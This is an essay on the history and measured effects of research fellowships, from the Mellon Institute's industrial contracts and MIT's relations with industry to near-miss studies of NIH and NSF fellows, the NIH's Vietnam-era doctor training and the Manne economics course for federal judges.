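Duncan thought that American factories wasted their chemists. Many firms hired them by the week or month, gave them too much routine work and let foremen interfere. They usually made research staff sign away all rights to their discoveries for, at best, some shares or a cash gift. Duncan considered 95% of factory research worse than useless, because each failure put managers off science. The British Board of Education's *An Experiment in Industrial Research* (1915) records his views and his contract. Thomas Lloyd Humberstone, who wrote the report, visited both universities in 1913. He admired Duncan and took much of his evidence from him.

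In autumn 1906 Duncan worked out the first arrangement by letter with E. Ray Speare, a businessman who complained that hardly anyone had studied the chemistry of washing clothes. Duncan told him that secrecy was the only possible obstacle, suggested a compromise, and reminded him that the university was taking part "solely for the purpose of increasing useful knowledge". The laundering fellowship, which dates from January 1907, paid Fred Faragher $500 a year plus a tenth of the net profits from his discoveries.

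In 1913 the bankers Andrew and Richard Mellon gave about $500,000 to make the Pittsburgh branch more secure. The Institute belonged to the University of Pittsburgh until 1927, but the Mellons appointed five of the nine members of its management committee, and those five chose their own successors.

### What the contract required

The company wrote one problem into the contract as the fellowship's only purpose and paid for each year in advance. The Institute's director nominated a chemist and the management committee made the appointment, so the company did not choose the fellow. The fellow worked full-time on the problem, apart from up to three hours of teaching a week, and had a separate laboratory that the Institute paid for. The company shared what it knew about the subject and could open its factory for large-scale trials. The director passed the fellow's progress reports to the company,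 and at the end the Institute returned any unspent money.

Everything the fellow discovered about the subject became the company's property. The company could have the fellow patent a discovery and hand over the patent, or it could keep the discovery secret and bar the fellow from patenting or disclosing it. In return, the company promised a cash bonus up to a stated maximum. A board of arbitration decided how much of it the fellow deserved, with one member from the Institute, one from the company and a third chosen by those two. F. Alexander McDermott, who studied uses for fruit waste, earned $1,000 a year and could win a bonus of up to $10,000. Other fellows had a share of the profits. These terms were better than most factory chemists got, but they also gave fellows a strong reason to look for results that would sell.

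During the fellowship, the fellow could publish only what the company considered harmless to its interests. By an agreed date the fellow had to write a monograph on the new scientific facts, leaving out the company's processes and costs. The Institute kept a copy in its archives for three years after the fellowship ended and could then publish it. A company that still objected could ask the arbitrators for a longer delay, and the contract set no limit on the delay. A Mellon fellow with a valuable result might therefore have little to show another employer for three years. National Research Fellows, by contrast, had to make all their results public.

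Sponsors may also have had some say over their rivals' research. Humberstone's list describes a second baking fellowship, which started in January 1911, as independent of the first but set up with its acquiescence. By the late 1920s the Institute ran only one investigation on a subject at a time, a rule that *Mellon Institute of Industrial Research*, an account of its work from that time, presents as a way of avoiding duplication. The rule also meant that a company could keep others from sponsoring work on its subject at the Institute for as long as it kept paying.

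### What the fellows worked on, and for how long

Humberstone listed 18 fellowships at Kansas and 44 at Pittsburgh up to February 1915. The subjects included bread, soap, glue, cement, petroleum, glass and turbine engines. The list gives no details for one Pittsburgh fellowship.

Most of the early fellowships ran for two years, and a few for three or four. But all 13 fellowships that began at Pittsburgh from January 1914 and whose terms Humberstone could print were for one year. Duncan had argued that these problems suited university laboratories because they needed two or three years of intensive effort. Many companies renewed, but one-year terms let them reconsider more often.

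Some fellows stayed with one industry for years. Henry Kohmann began studying bread at Kansas in 1908, and in 1913 he was still on a baking fellowship, now at Pittsburgh, with two years left to run. Others changed subjects according to what companies would pay for. Edward Weidlein went from whale glands to copper extraction, and W. E. Vawter went from a natural asphalt to the effect of electricity on chemical reactions and then to land development.

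Duncan claimed that he accepted only problems with a reasonable chance of adding to chemical knowledge. Some of the fellowships did add to it. The glass fellowship produced a new way to measure the surface tension of molten glass, and Weidlein published some of his whale results in a chemistry journal in 1912. At least four fellows earned doctorates from Kansas or Pittsburgh between fellowships. Humberstone judged the work scientific in spirit, although he admitted that a few fellows, anxious for results, had resorted to "hit and miss" methods.

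The largest project on the list in its early years was a study of Pittsburgh's smoke rather than of a product. Anonymous Pittsburgh businessmen paid about $39,000 for it over three years. The staff, who included a botanist, a psychologist, a lawyer and several doctors and architects, aimed to measure what smoke cost the city, find out who was making it and recommend ways of dealing with offenders. Private money could therefore pay for research that was awkward for local industry, but these donors had given up the usual commercial return, and Humberstone counted their money as a public benefaction.

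The University of Kansas dropped the scheme soon after Duncan gave up his professorship there in 1913. The authorities decided they could not justify the state's contribution of about $5,500 a year. A smaller state research division replaced it and worked on natural gas, sewage, water softening and the state's minerals. Kansas chemists therefore changed topics when their funder changed, much as biochemists did when Warren Weaver's money arrived.

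### How many fellows joined their sponsors

The contract gave the company a right to hire its fellow, even before the fellowship ended, if the director agreed and the fellow accepted the terms. Humberstone listed a good chance of a permanent job among the advantages for fellows. He thought the manufacturer benefited by getting a chemist who already knew the industry's problems.

We can't tell from the Board of Education report how often this happened, because Humberstone's lists leave out the companies' names and what the fellows did next. His one clear example is the enamel fellowship at Kansas, whose donors hired the fellows to manufacture the new enamel. But the two enamel fellows, A. J. Weith and F. P. Brock, reappear in his list on the varnish fellowship soon after their enamel work should have ended, so they either worked for the enamel company briefly or joined it later.

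Whether such hiring enlarged the profession depends on what the companies would have done otherwise. Duncan thought manufacturers wanted good chemists but didn't know where to find them or how to use them, so a successful fellowship might create a job that had not existed. Invention & Technology, a magazine of engineering history, supports this in its entry on the Institute as a historic landmark, which credits the Institute with educating hundreds of fellows for industrial research and persuading manufacturers that research was worth paying for. The entry also names companies that grew out of the fellows' work, including Dow-Corning and the chemical division of Union Carbide. This is good evidence that some fellowships led to new employers, but an entry commemorating the Institute is unlikely to mention fellowships that led nowhere.

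The Institute also gave a small bakery's fellow a library, equipment and advice from other specialists that the bakery could not have afforded. Fellows could test their ideas in a working factory and then return to a laboratory where no foreman could interrupt them. Duncan insisted that the director have no financial stake in any fellow's results, so that companies would trust him with their secrets.

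The main objection is secrecy. A mid-1930s report in *Nature*, also titled *Mellon Institute of Industrial Research*, counted 582 American patents, 18 books, 122 bulletins and 1,727 papers from the Institute. Companies and trade associations had given it more than $10 million in 24 years. The Institute's staff clearly published, with about three papers for every patent. But these totals don't show what companies held back, or how out of date the monographs were by the time outsiders could read them. The Institute also had a small department for pure chemistry, whose papers probably account for some of the total.

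### Contracts and fundamental research at MIT

Arthur Noyes, an MIT graduate with a doctorate from Leipzig, believed that industrial chemists needed a thorough grounding in physical science. MIT was then an undergraduate engineering school, and he wanted it to become a research university. In 1903 he founded the Research Laboratory of Physical Chemistry and provided half the money himself. According to the MIT Department of Chemistry's *Our History*, the laboratory's students earned MIT's first three PhDs in 1907.

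William Walker, another MIT chemist and an associate of the consultant Arthur D. Little, thought students should learn from the problems companies faced, such as cost, safety and moving a reaction from a flask to a factory. In 1908 he founded the Research Laboratory of Applied Chemistry to win research contracts from industry. Few American firms had their own laboratories, so there was demand for its research. According to the Science History Institute's *Arthur D. Little, William H. Walker, and Warren K. Lewis*, students worked on problems that chemical companies brought in, and the companies also supplied fellowships. Walker therefore had a source of income that Noyes lacked.

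Invention & Technology's *America's High-Tech Triumph* describes the years-long dispute between the two men, which Walker's side eventually won. Walker had already combined a loose collection of chemistry and mechanical engineering courses into a single programme. Teaching came to be based on "unit operations", Little's idea that the great variety of industrial processes is made up of a few basic steps, such as distillation, filtration and heat transfer. In 1916 Walker and his younger colleague Warren Lewis opened the School of Chemical Engineering Practice. Students on its five-year master's course spent nine months in six industrial plants, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *New Chemical Course at M.I.T*. Chemical engineering became a separate department in 1920, with Lewis as its head.

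Unit operations are a strong counterexample to the usual criticism that company money narrows what students learn, because an engineer who understood distillation could use it in an oil refinery or a soap works. Contact with many companies may have helped, since a teacher who saw only one firm's problems would have had less reason to look for what different processes had in common.

The contracts tied MIT's staff closely to industry. By January 1920 more than 120 companies had retained MIT as a consultant under its "Technology Plan", according to The Harvard Crimson. Lewis advised Standard Oil of New Jersey from 1919, helped make its refining more efficient, and added the new methods to MIT's courses. In 1927 Robert Haslam, the head of the Practice School, assembled fifteen MIT staff and graduates to set up a research organisation for the company in Louisiana.

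Noyes left MIT in 1919 for Throop College in Pasadena, the future California Institute of Technology, which had been trying to recruit him for years. According to Caltech's account, one trustee pledged $25,000 in 1914 towards a chemistry building for him, and another offered $20,000 for equipment and salaries if he would settle in Pasadena permanently. Noyes first agreed to divide his time for two years as an experiment. He may also have been unhappy at MIT, but a new laboratory was reason enough to move, so his departure doesn't show that the contracts drove him out.

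### Why MIT changed course around 1930

Some of the pressure to do less work for companies came from companies themselves. Around 1930, MIT's governing board was looking for a research physicist to become president. Its members included Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, and Frank Jewett, the founding director of Bell Laboratories. *A Progress Studies History of Early MIT* (Gilliam, 2022), drawing on Philip Alexander's history of the university, reports that Jewett told their candidate, the Princeton physicist Karl Compton, that large firms now trained their own staff in techniques that were often proprietary. They needed MIT to provide graduates with a broad scientific education and, if possible, some research experience.

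Compton took the job and shifted MIT towards pure research. He limited industrial consulting to one day a week and taxed professors' outside income. Vannevar Bush and other applied researchers objected, since some of them had spent most of their research time on projects with companies. MIT later abandoned the rule, but after the Second World War federal money for basic research pushed the university in the same direction.

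General Electric and Bell had their own large laboratories and could put scientists to use immediately. Gilliam thinks that industries without such laboratories have lost a valuable partner, and he would like somebody to revive the older model, though he accepts that Compton's decision was reasonable at the time. Noyes's kind of science thus gained ground at MIT a decade after he left, backed by industrialists who had their own uses for it. In *Institutes for innovation*, a doctoral thesis comparing MIT with the Mellon Institute, Spero argues that MIT's informal dealings with companies gradually became a formal system that combined fundamental science with research useful to industry.

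### Two institutions in a growing profession

The Mellon Institute was small compared with American chemistry as a whole. The American Chemical Society had 3,079 members when Duncan's scheme began, according to *Mellon Institute and the Fellowship System of Industrial Research* (Beal, 1943). The Institute had 38 fellows in 1915 and about 110 researchers by the late 1920s. The number of scientists in the chemical industry's own laboratories grew from 1,102 in 1921 to 3,225 in 1933, by Gilliam's figures. Several hundred former fellows could have made up a noticeable share of that growth, but companies were already moving towards research. General Electric and Du Pont had opened laboratories in 1901 and 1902, before Duncan had signed up anyone.

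Other universities took company fellowships. Rutgers' *Industrial Fellowships* lists sponsors of its entomology department from 1922, starting with a maker of crop sprayers. The terms there may have been quite different. The Mellon Institute and MIT are unusually successful examples, since both were rich and lasted long enough to commemorate their own histories. The Kansas scheme, which came first, closed within seven years.

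The two cases show how much chemists' independence depended on the number of possible sponsors. A Mellon fellow relied on one company for money, data and permission to publish, but a chemist who fell out with a baker could still look for work with a glassmaker, an oil company or a university. That choice probably protected chemists' independence more than any clause in Duncan's contract. Researchers in a field with only a handful of possible sponsors would not have it.

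## Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed

Historians of the Rockefeller and Mellon fellowships have mostly followed the winners, so they can't tell us what those people would have done without a fellowship. Government programmes allow a better comparison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks outside scientists to score applications and keeps records of the applicants it turns down. Economists have used those records to compare people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed one.

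### How the method works

Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. The invented figures below give the average number of papers that applicants at each score publish over the next five years.

| Score | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
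| Papers | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

Fellows publish 7.5 papers on average and rejected applicants publish 4. The fellowship accounts for an estimated one paper of that difference, and the other 2.5 come from selection, because reviewers tend to favour people who would publish more anyway. On both sides of the cutoff, applicants publish half a paper more for every two points of score. If the rejected applicants' trend had continued, those at the cutoff score of 70 would have published 5.5 papers without the fellowship, but they published 6.5.

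This method, called regression discontinuity, works because scores contain some luck. A different group of reviewers might have swapped the applicants who scored 69 and 70, so the two should be alike even in things nobody measured, such as determination. The method fails if applicants can push their own scores over the cutoff, or if something besides the fellowship also changes there.

The estimate holds only for people near the cutoff. Everyone who scored 78 became a fellow, so there is no direct evidence of how many papers such strong applicants would have published without this fellowship. Extending the rejected applicants' trend to that score gives 7.5 papers, again one fewer than the fellows published. But applicants that strong might have won another fellowship and published 8.5 papers anyway, and the data in the table are consistent with either possibility.

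Real programmes also make exceptions. Suppose that crossing the cutoff raises the chance of an award only from 20% to 80%, and that average papers jump by 0.6. The cutoff changed the outcome of the competition for 60% of applicants, so economists divide one jump by the other:

effect = 0.6 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1 paper

They call this version "fuzzy" and the version without exceptions "sharp".

### Extra papers from NIH postdoctoral fellowships

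The NIH's main individual fellowship for new PhDs, the F32, usually lasts about two years. Applicants write their own research proposals and find their own mentors and hosts, unlike the young physicians in the NIH's Associate Training Program, who worked in NIH laboratories.

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined all applications for these fellowships from 1980 to 2000. It found that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Regression discontinuity gave a similar estimate to an ordinary regression, which compares fellows with unsuccessful applicants after adjusting for measured differences. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods can go wrong in different ways.

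Losing applicants rarely go without money, so the estimate of one extra paper from two years of funding compares the fellowship with the next best source of money. The effect compared with no money at all could be much larger. Rejected applicants can take a postdoctoral job on a mentor's grant, apply to a foundation, or try the NIH again. In a companion study of the NIH's standard research grants, which go to established scientists as well as new ones, Jacob and Lefgren found a gain of only 7%. They suggested that researchers who are turned down for an NIH grant simply move to another source of funding.

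A new field may have only one or two funders, so some rejected applicants would have to leave it. Fellowships there could therefore matter more than the NIH results suggest, but a count of papers might miss this effect. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a fellow publishes six papers in the new field, while a rejected applicant goes back to genetics and publishes five there. The usual comparison would show a gain of one paper, although the new field gained six. But the fellow may also have to leave when the money runs out, as young biophysicists did in the 1930s.

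Some programmes show no gain. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and losers of a Russian competition in medicine. The winners' articles and citations grew no faster afterwards than those of rejected applicants, and winners were no more likely to defend a doctoral dissertation. Pooling the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, which the author attributes to winners already publishing often and maturing as scientists with or without a grant. Regression discontinuity is meant to remove this bias, since applicants just above and just below a cutoff should be maturing at about the same rate, but the method depends on the funder following its scores.

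### When officials depart from the scores

Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found that the NIH often doesn't fund fellowship applications strictly in order of their scores. They studied applicants for NIH fellowships from 1996 to 2008 and interviewed staff who take part in the funding decisions. Outside reviewers score each application, but each NIH institute then makes its own choice. Its staff read the strongest applications in full, consider the training on offer, and argue for the proposals that best match the institute's priorities. The institute's director or a deputy makes the final decision.

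About one application in eight got a decision that did not match its score, with the share ranging from about 7% in some funding rounds to 21% in others. An institute might pass over an applicant with a better score to fund one whose project it preferred. Ginther and Heggeness had already argued in 2020 that this much discretion leaves no real cutoff, so neither the sharp nor the fuzzy version of the method is valid for these awards. They also object that Jacob and Lefgren grouped applications by institute and year, although institutes decide in several rounds a year.

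Discretion is a problem because the exceptions are not random. If staff choose someone below the line because they think that person is especially promising, the person may go on to do well for reasons the score does not capture. The fuzzy version is designed to handle exceptions, though, and one in eight is not many. The lack of a preset cutoff is a more serious objection. If staff pick fellows until the money runs out and the line falls there, their choices have helped to decide its position.

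Heggeness and colleagues matched each fellowship applicant with the most similar applicants who had the opposite result. They then compared how many later won an NIH research grant, especially an R01, which typically establishes a scientist as an independent project leader. Among all applicants, 19.2% of fellows later won an R01, compared with 8.8% of the rest. Matching on the review score alone reduced this gap from 10.4 percentage points to 2.6, while matching on the score, institute, funding round and personal characteristics reduced it to 4.6. More than half of the raw gap therefore came from selection. For NIH research grants of any kind, the effect was between 4.0 and 6.3 points.

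The size of the effect is less certain than these ranges suggest. When the researchers trimmed their sample to make the two groups more alike and then matched on the score alone, the R01 effect fell to one point, which they could not distinguish from zero. With the fullest matching, it was 5.1 points. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, an earlier working paper by Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018), estimated it at 4.6 to 6.1 points.

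One weakness of matching is that it assumes the institutes' choices among applicants with similar scores and backgrounds were unrelated to future success. But the researchers learned from their interviews that staff read the whole application, including the research proposal, which the researchers' data do not describe. If staff are any good at spotting promise, matching gives the fellowship some of the credit for their judgement. Heggeness and colleagues argue that applicants to one institute are so alike that little of this bias can remain. They also point out an opposite bias, because some rejected applicants found money elsewhere, which makes the fellowship look less useful than it was.

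Fellows were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than similar applicants to apply for an NIH research grant again, so part of the gain may come from keeping people applying. Writing a proposal early in a career may also make the next one less daunting, although unsuccessful applicants got that practice too.

Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a two-year fellowship at about $120,000, in 2018 prices. A hundred fellowships would cost $12 million and, by their estimates, produce between 2.6 and 4.6 extra R01 holders, at roughly $2.6 million to $4.6 million each. This calculation leaves out the value of the research the fellows did during those two years, and of the scientists who succeed without an R01. Even so, the cost per extra R01 holder is much higher than the cost per fellow, as in the worked example for MATS.

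Officials' discretion to fund applicants out of order undermines this comparison, but it is also evidence about how fellowships can affect a field's direction. NIH fellows choose their own topics, much as National Research Fellows did in the 1920s, yet officials can still favour the topics they want when they decide whom to fund. Some out-of-order decisions had administrative causes, and nobody has shown how many were about topics.

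### Runners-up for a graduate fellowship

The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship pays for three years of doctoral study and was worth $138,000 in total in 2021. The Foundation publishes the names of winners and runners-up, called honourable mentions, but not their scores. In *Training across the academy*, Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) therefore could not compare applicants just above and below a cutoff score. Instead, they matched winners from 1995 to 2005 with runners-up of the same gender and with similar records who had entered the same kind of graduate department at about the same time. The matched sample had 3,678 students in engineering, the life sciences, mathematics and the physical sciences, and the social sciences.

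Winning a fellowship raised the chance of completing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points, in a group where 85% finished. It raised the chance of a postdoctoral post as a first job by 5.7 points and of an academic research job by 4.3. But it had no detectable effect on the chance of a first job in research of any kind, which was 86% for winners and 87% for runners-up, or on the chance of a tenure-track post. The fellowship seems to have moved new PhDs from other research jobs into universities and added few people to research as a whole.

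Winners published somewhat more than applicants who narrowly missed, by about a tenth of the average after adjusting for the number of co-authors, and their papers received about 4.5 more citations each. Winners were also four percentage points more likely to publish with their adviser. Graddy-Reed and colleagues took this as evidence against their concern that fellows would miss out on training because they didn't have to work as assistants on a professor's project, as many doctoral students do. A few people they surveyed did feel isolated, including one fellow whose department had not supported the proposed project.

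The effect was weaker among the 10% of students who published most in each division. Winning did not increase their number of papers, though there was weak evidence that it brought more citations. This comparison is flawed because the researchers identified the top 10% partly by papers published after the award. About 12% of winners reached that group, compared with 7% of runners-up. If the fellowship helped put them there, a comparison within the group will miss that help. The group also had only 184 students. An earlier study of life scientists, with Graddy-Reed as lead author, is more convincing on this point because it divided students by whether they had published before the award. Those who had not published accounted for most of the gain.

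Runners-up are also a slightly imperfect stand-in for people without a fellowship, because an honourable mention is itself a form of recognition. One recipient said it had raised their confidence in their ideas. Another was glad not to have won the money, because losing "forced me to raise all of my own funding through other means".

### Scientists who lost and did better

Some evidence suggests that this runner-up was not alone. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an R01 with 623 who narrowly lost. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first application to the NIH. The R01s were grants averaging $1.3 million over five years, not fellowships. Before the decision, the two groups were indistinguishable on all eleven characteristics checked, including their earlier papers and the standing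 of their universities.

Over the next ten years, the two groups published about the same number of papers per person, but the applicants who narrowly missed wrote more "hit" papers, those among the 5% most cited in their subject and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. They kept their lead in the second five years, although they had received $290,000 less NIH money per person in the first five.

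These figures cover only people who stayed in the NIH system by applying for or receiving another grant, and more of the narrow losers had left. A year after the decision, the share still active was about 11 percentage points lower among the losers, and the gap was about the same in the seventh year. Using regression discontinuity, Wang and colleagues estimated that one narrow loss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving the system permanently within ten years. If the weaker losers were the ones who left, the remaining losers would look better on average even if none of them had improved.

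A rough calculation shows how much dropout could explain. Suppose the two groups were equally good and would have had a hit rate of 13.3% if everybody had stayed. Suppose also that all the winners stayed, while 12% of the losers left and would never have written a hit. If those leavers would have published about as much as everyone else, the remaining losers' hit rate would be 13.3 ÷ 0.88, or about 15.1%. Even in this extreme case, the rate is below the observed 16.1%.

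Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test of whether dropout among the losers explained the gap. They removed the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until the same share of each group remained. This raised the winners' hit rate, as if only the least successful winners had quit. The losers' papers still had 17% higher odds of being hits, compared with 25% in the first five years and 19% in the second before the removal. Dropout therefore probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

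It is unclear what explains the rest of the losers' lead. They did not gain it by finding better-known collaborators, changing institutions or switching subjects. They moved slightly towards fashionable topics, but this did not account for the gap. Wang and colleagues think failure may have taught the losers something or made them work harder, but they could not show this directly with their data.

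The size of the effect is also open to doubt. Ginther and Heggeness's warning about discretion applies to R01s as well as fellowships. Wang and colleagues used the fuzzy method and found no sign that applicants had bunched on one side of the line, but their estimates are not very precise. For example, the increase in hit papers per person is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't justify turning people away, as Wang and colleagues say. The losers who stayed wrote about a fifth more hits each than the winners, but there were about an eighth fewer of them, so the two groups produced roughly the same number of hits in total (1.21 × 0.88 is about 1.06). Turning people away would have left a funder trying to enlarge a field with fewer people and almost no more hits.

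### Effects that a cutoff can't show

All these studies follow individual careers in established fields. The NIH's fellows entered subjects that already had journals, university departments and a large public funder, and economists can count later R01s only because the NIH existed to award them. Comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff cannot show whether a field would have existed without the programme, because any field the programme created would exist for both groups.

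The comparison is also misleading when fellows affect the careers of rejected applicants. If a fellow takes the only job in a small field ahead of an equally good rejected applicant, the comparison shows a gain of one researcher, although the field has gained none. If a fellow instead founds an organisation and hires the rejected applicant, both work in the field, so the comparison shows no effect, although the programme created both jobs. In a field of a few hundred people, either error could matter more than the measured difference between the groups.

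In a young field, evaluators can count work that belongs to the field, which is a more useful outcome than papers of any kind. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* evaluates a programme for early-career cancer researchers studying how proven treatments come into ordinary use. The evaluators compared 55 fellows with 47 rejected applicants from 2014 to 2017. They removed the names from publications and grants and sorted each one by whether it belonged to the new field, which comes close to measuring research direction. The fellows did better on this measure, but the evaluators had no cutoff that would let them compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed, and the programme may have chosen people who were already moving into the field.

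Histories of fellowships and near-miss studies also describe different people. Historians write about fellows like Pauling and Delbrück, who were probably never close to rejection, while near-miss studies describe the last few people a programme admitted. A programme might owe most of its value to two or three exceptional fellows and still show no jump in outcomes at its cutoff. Exceptional fellows might also have succeeded without the programme, as the weak results for the top graduate students suggest. To find out, a programme would have to turn away some of its strongest applicants at random, and few selective programmes would agree to that.

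## Two training programmes that changed what people did afterwards

Two American training programmes came closer than most to choosing people at random, although neither intended to. During the Vietnam War, many young doctors applied to train at the NIH mainly to meet their military obligation, and the interviewers had little evidence for choosing between them. The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges admitted judges in the order they applied. Economists have followed the people who attended each programme to see whether the training changed the kind of work they did and how much they produced.

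### Young doctors at the NIH

The NIH started its Associate Training Program in 1953 with about 15 doctors. Associates usually arrived after two years of hospital training and spent two or three years doing research under NIH scientists in Bethesda, Maryland. Some also treated patients in the research hospital there, and the NIH ran evening courses in basic science for the associates.

By the late 1960s the armed forces were drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Serving as an officer in the US Public Health Service, which included the NIH, counted as military service. The programme grew to 229 associates by 1973. Former associates later called themselves "Yellow Berets", a self-mocking reference to the army's Green Berets.

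The war brought doctors into the programme who might otherwise never have considered research. Anthony Fauci, who arrived as an associate and later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, thought that without the programme he would have served in the Navy and gone back to New York. In 1998 he said, "I would probably be practicing medicine right now on 69th Street."

*Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 male doctors whom the NIH interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. Researchers had assumed that the records of the unsuccessful interviewees were lost, until the NIH's archivist found their index cards at the National Archives in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues traced the careers of both groups up to 2017 through medical licences, CVs and obituaries, and lost track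 of only 13 men.

The interviewers had a hard job, because most applicants had never done research and about 60% had published nothing. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, believed he got his place because he had studied literature. The scientist who interviewed him was married to a poet, who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), the recollections of staff and alumni imply that the final choice depended more on chance in the interview than on hidden signs of ability.

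Still, the choice of attendees was not random. They had published 1.0 papers on average before applying, compared with 0.6 for the others. They were also more likely to belong to a medical honour society (38% against 26%) and to have studied at Harvard (14% against 7.5%).

### Separating the training from the selection

The draft lottery doesn't solve this problem. From 1969 the government drew birth dates at random to decide which young men to call up first, and economists have used the lottery to study how military service affects earnings. Researchers could have compared doctors by lottery number if a bad draw had made them more likely to join the NIH, but doctors had already used their student deferments and were on a separate list for service, so their birth dates made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues checked this by working out which number each of 1,898 applicants would have drawn.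 The 978 whose numbers were called were no more likely to attend than the rest.

Regression discontinuity was not an option either, because no interview scores survive. Azoulay and colleagues instead weighted the applicants so that the two groups had similar records. They estimated each man's chance of attending from his record, including his medical school, publications and the number of NIH institutes he had applied to. Each man's weight was one divided by his estimated chance of being in the group he was in. A man who didn't attend despite a strong record counts as several people, because he stands in for the many similar men who attended.

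In the invented example below, each row has 100 applicants, and attending adds 20 papers to anyone's career.

| Applicants | Attended | Weight | Papers each | Did not attend | Weight | Papers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already published | 80 | 1.25 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Not yet published | 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 60 | 1.67 | 20 |

Without weights, attendees average 67 papers and the others 30. This gap of 37 is too large because most attendees had published before they applied. With weights, the two rows count equally for both groups, so the averages become 60 and 40 and the gap becomes the correct 20.

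A second set of weights accounted for doctors who left research as soon as their training ended and so had little chance to publish. It reduced the estimated gain in papers only slightly, from 69% to 64%.

### How much the programme changed careers

The table compares the raw figures with the weighted estimates. Papers, citations and grants all date from after the end of training.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect |
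|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Last job focused on research | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
| Papers | 77.8 | 37.3 | +64% |
| Citations | 5,131 | 1,988 | +78% |
| NIH grants | $12.4 million | $4.5 million | +85% |
| Own trainees who later won an R01 grant | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |
| Joined the research elite (such as the National Academies) | 7.7% | 2.2% | +2.5 points |

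The odds of starting in a research-focused job doubled for attendees, though Azoulay and colleagues describe attendees as twice as likely to start in one. If 46% of a group would have started in research without the programme and 63% did with it, the odds would double from 46:54 to 63:37, but the chance would rise by a little over a third.

These effects are much larger than the 20% gain in papers that Jacob and Lefgren found for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships. This is probably because applicants for those fellowships had already chosen research, whereas many of the doctors would otherwise have gone into private practice.

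Most of the doctors who didn't attend had other ways into research. More than half of them took a first job in academia, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. So, as with the postdoctoral fellowships, the study compares the programme with the next best option. When Azoulay and colleagues dropped 218 non-attendees who went straight from hospital training into permanent jobs, and so probably had the least research training, the estimated gain in papers fell from 64% to 48%.

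The gain also shrank, from 77% for men who applied between 1970 and 1972 to 15%, which could be due to chance, for those who applied between 1973 and 1975. The effect on first jobs held up better, at about 14 points. The draft was ending by then, so the applicants may have been weaker, but Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that other institutions had begun to offer good research training. If they are right, a programme can lose much of its effect simply because the field around it has matured.

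The weights cannot correct for anything the index cards leave out. If interviewers could spot drive or curiosity, some of the 64% is due to their judgement. Azoulay and colleagues doubt this, partly because many studies have found that unstructured interviews add little to a CV. In 1979, for example, the state legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students, all of whom it had rejected after interviews. Those students did as well as their classmates, although doing well at medical school doesn't necessarily show a talent for research.

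Two further checks support the result. The gain was at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, about whom the interviewers knew least. By one standard calculation, unmeasured differences between the groups could explain away the gain in papers only if they were about 1.7 times as strongly related to attendance as the measured ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the index cards contain so little information about motivation.

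### More laboratory science

To measure direction, Azoulay and colleagues used the subject terms that indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach to almost every biomedical article. They sorted the doctors' papers into four styles:

- Basic science papers had terms for laboratory work, such as molecules, cells or fruit flies, but none for a disease.
- Translational papers had both kinds of term. Translational research carries findings between the laboratory and the patient.
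- Clinical trials formed a style of their own.
- "Other clinical" papers were about a disease but had no laboratory terms and did not report a trial.

The four styles covered 93% of the papers. Among the 2,584 doctors who published anything after training, the programme raised the total number of papers by 48%. Basic science papers rose by 120%, translational papers and clinical trials by 54% each, and other clinical papers by 12%. The 12% rise could be due to chance.

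Azoulay and colleagues emphasise that the doctors acquired a translational style. Some of their evidence supports this, since attendees published about twice as many papers as similar non-attendees in journals known for translational work. But translational papers overall rose only slightly faster than papers of all kinds, and the clearest change was a shift towards laboratory research.

Warren Weaver set topics at the Rockefeller Foundation, but the NIH got this result without doing so. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate on its staff, thought associates should choose their own problems rather than work as servants on their mentors' projects. The campus probably influenced their choices anyway. The research hospital had laboratories next to the wards on each floor, and the associates worked beside scientists who studied patients' diseases in the laboratory. Many associates had never worked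 in one before.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

Henry Manne was an early promoter of law and economics, which uses economic ideas such as costs and incentives to analyse legal rules. In 1976 he started a course to teach these ideas to sitting federal judges, with money from large companies and conservative foundations. His centre paid for a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families. But the early courses ran six days a week for three weeks, and classes sometimes went from nine in the morning until ten at night. Later courses lasted two weeks.

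The lecturers included Milton Friedman, an advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was well to his left. The balance was partly for show. George Priest, a regular instructor, observed that the liberals taught safe topics and that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended the programme.

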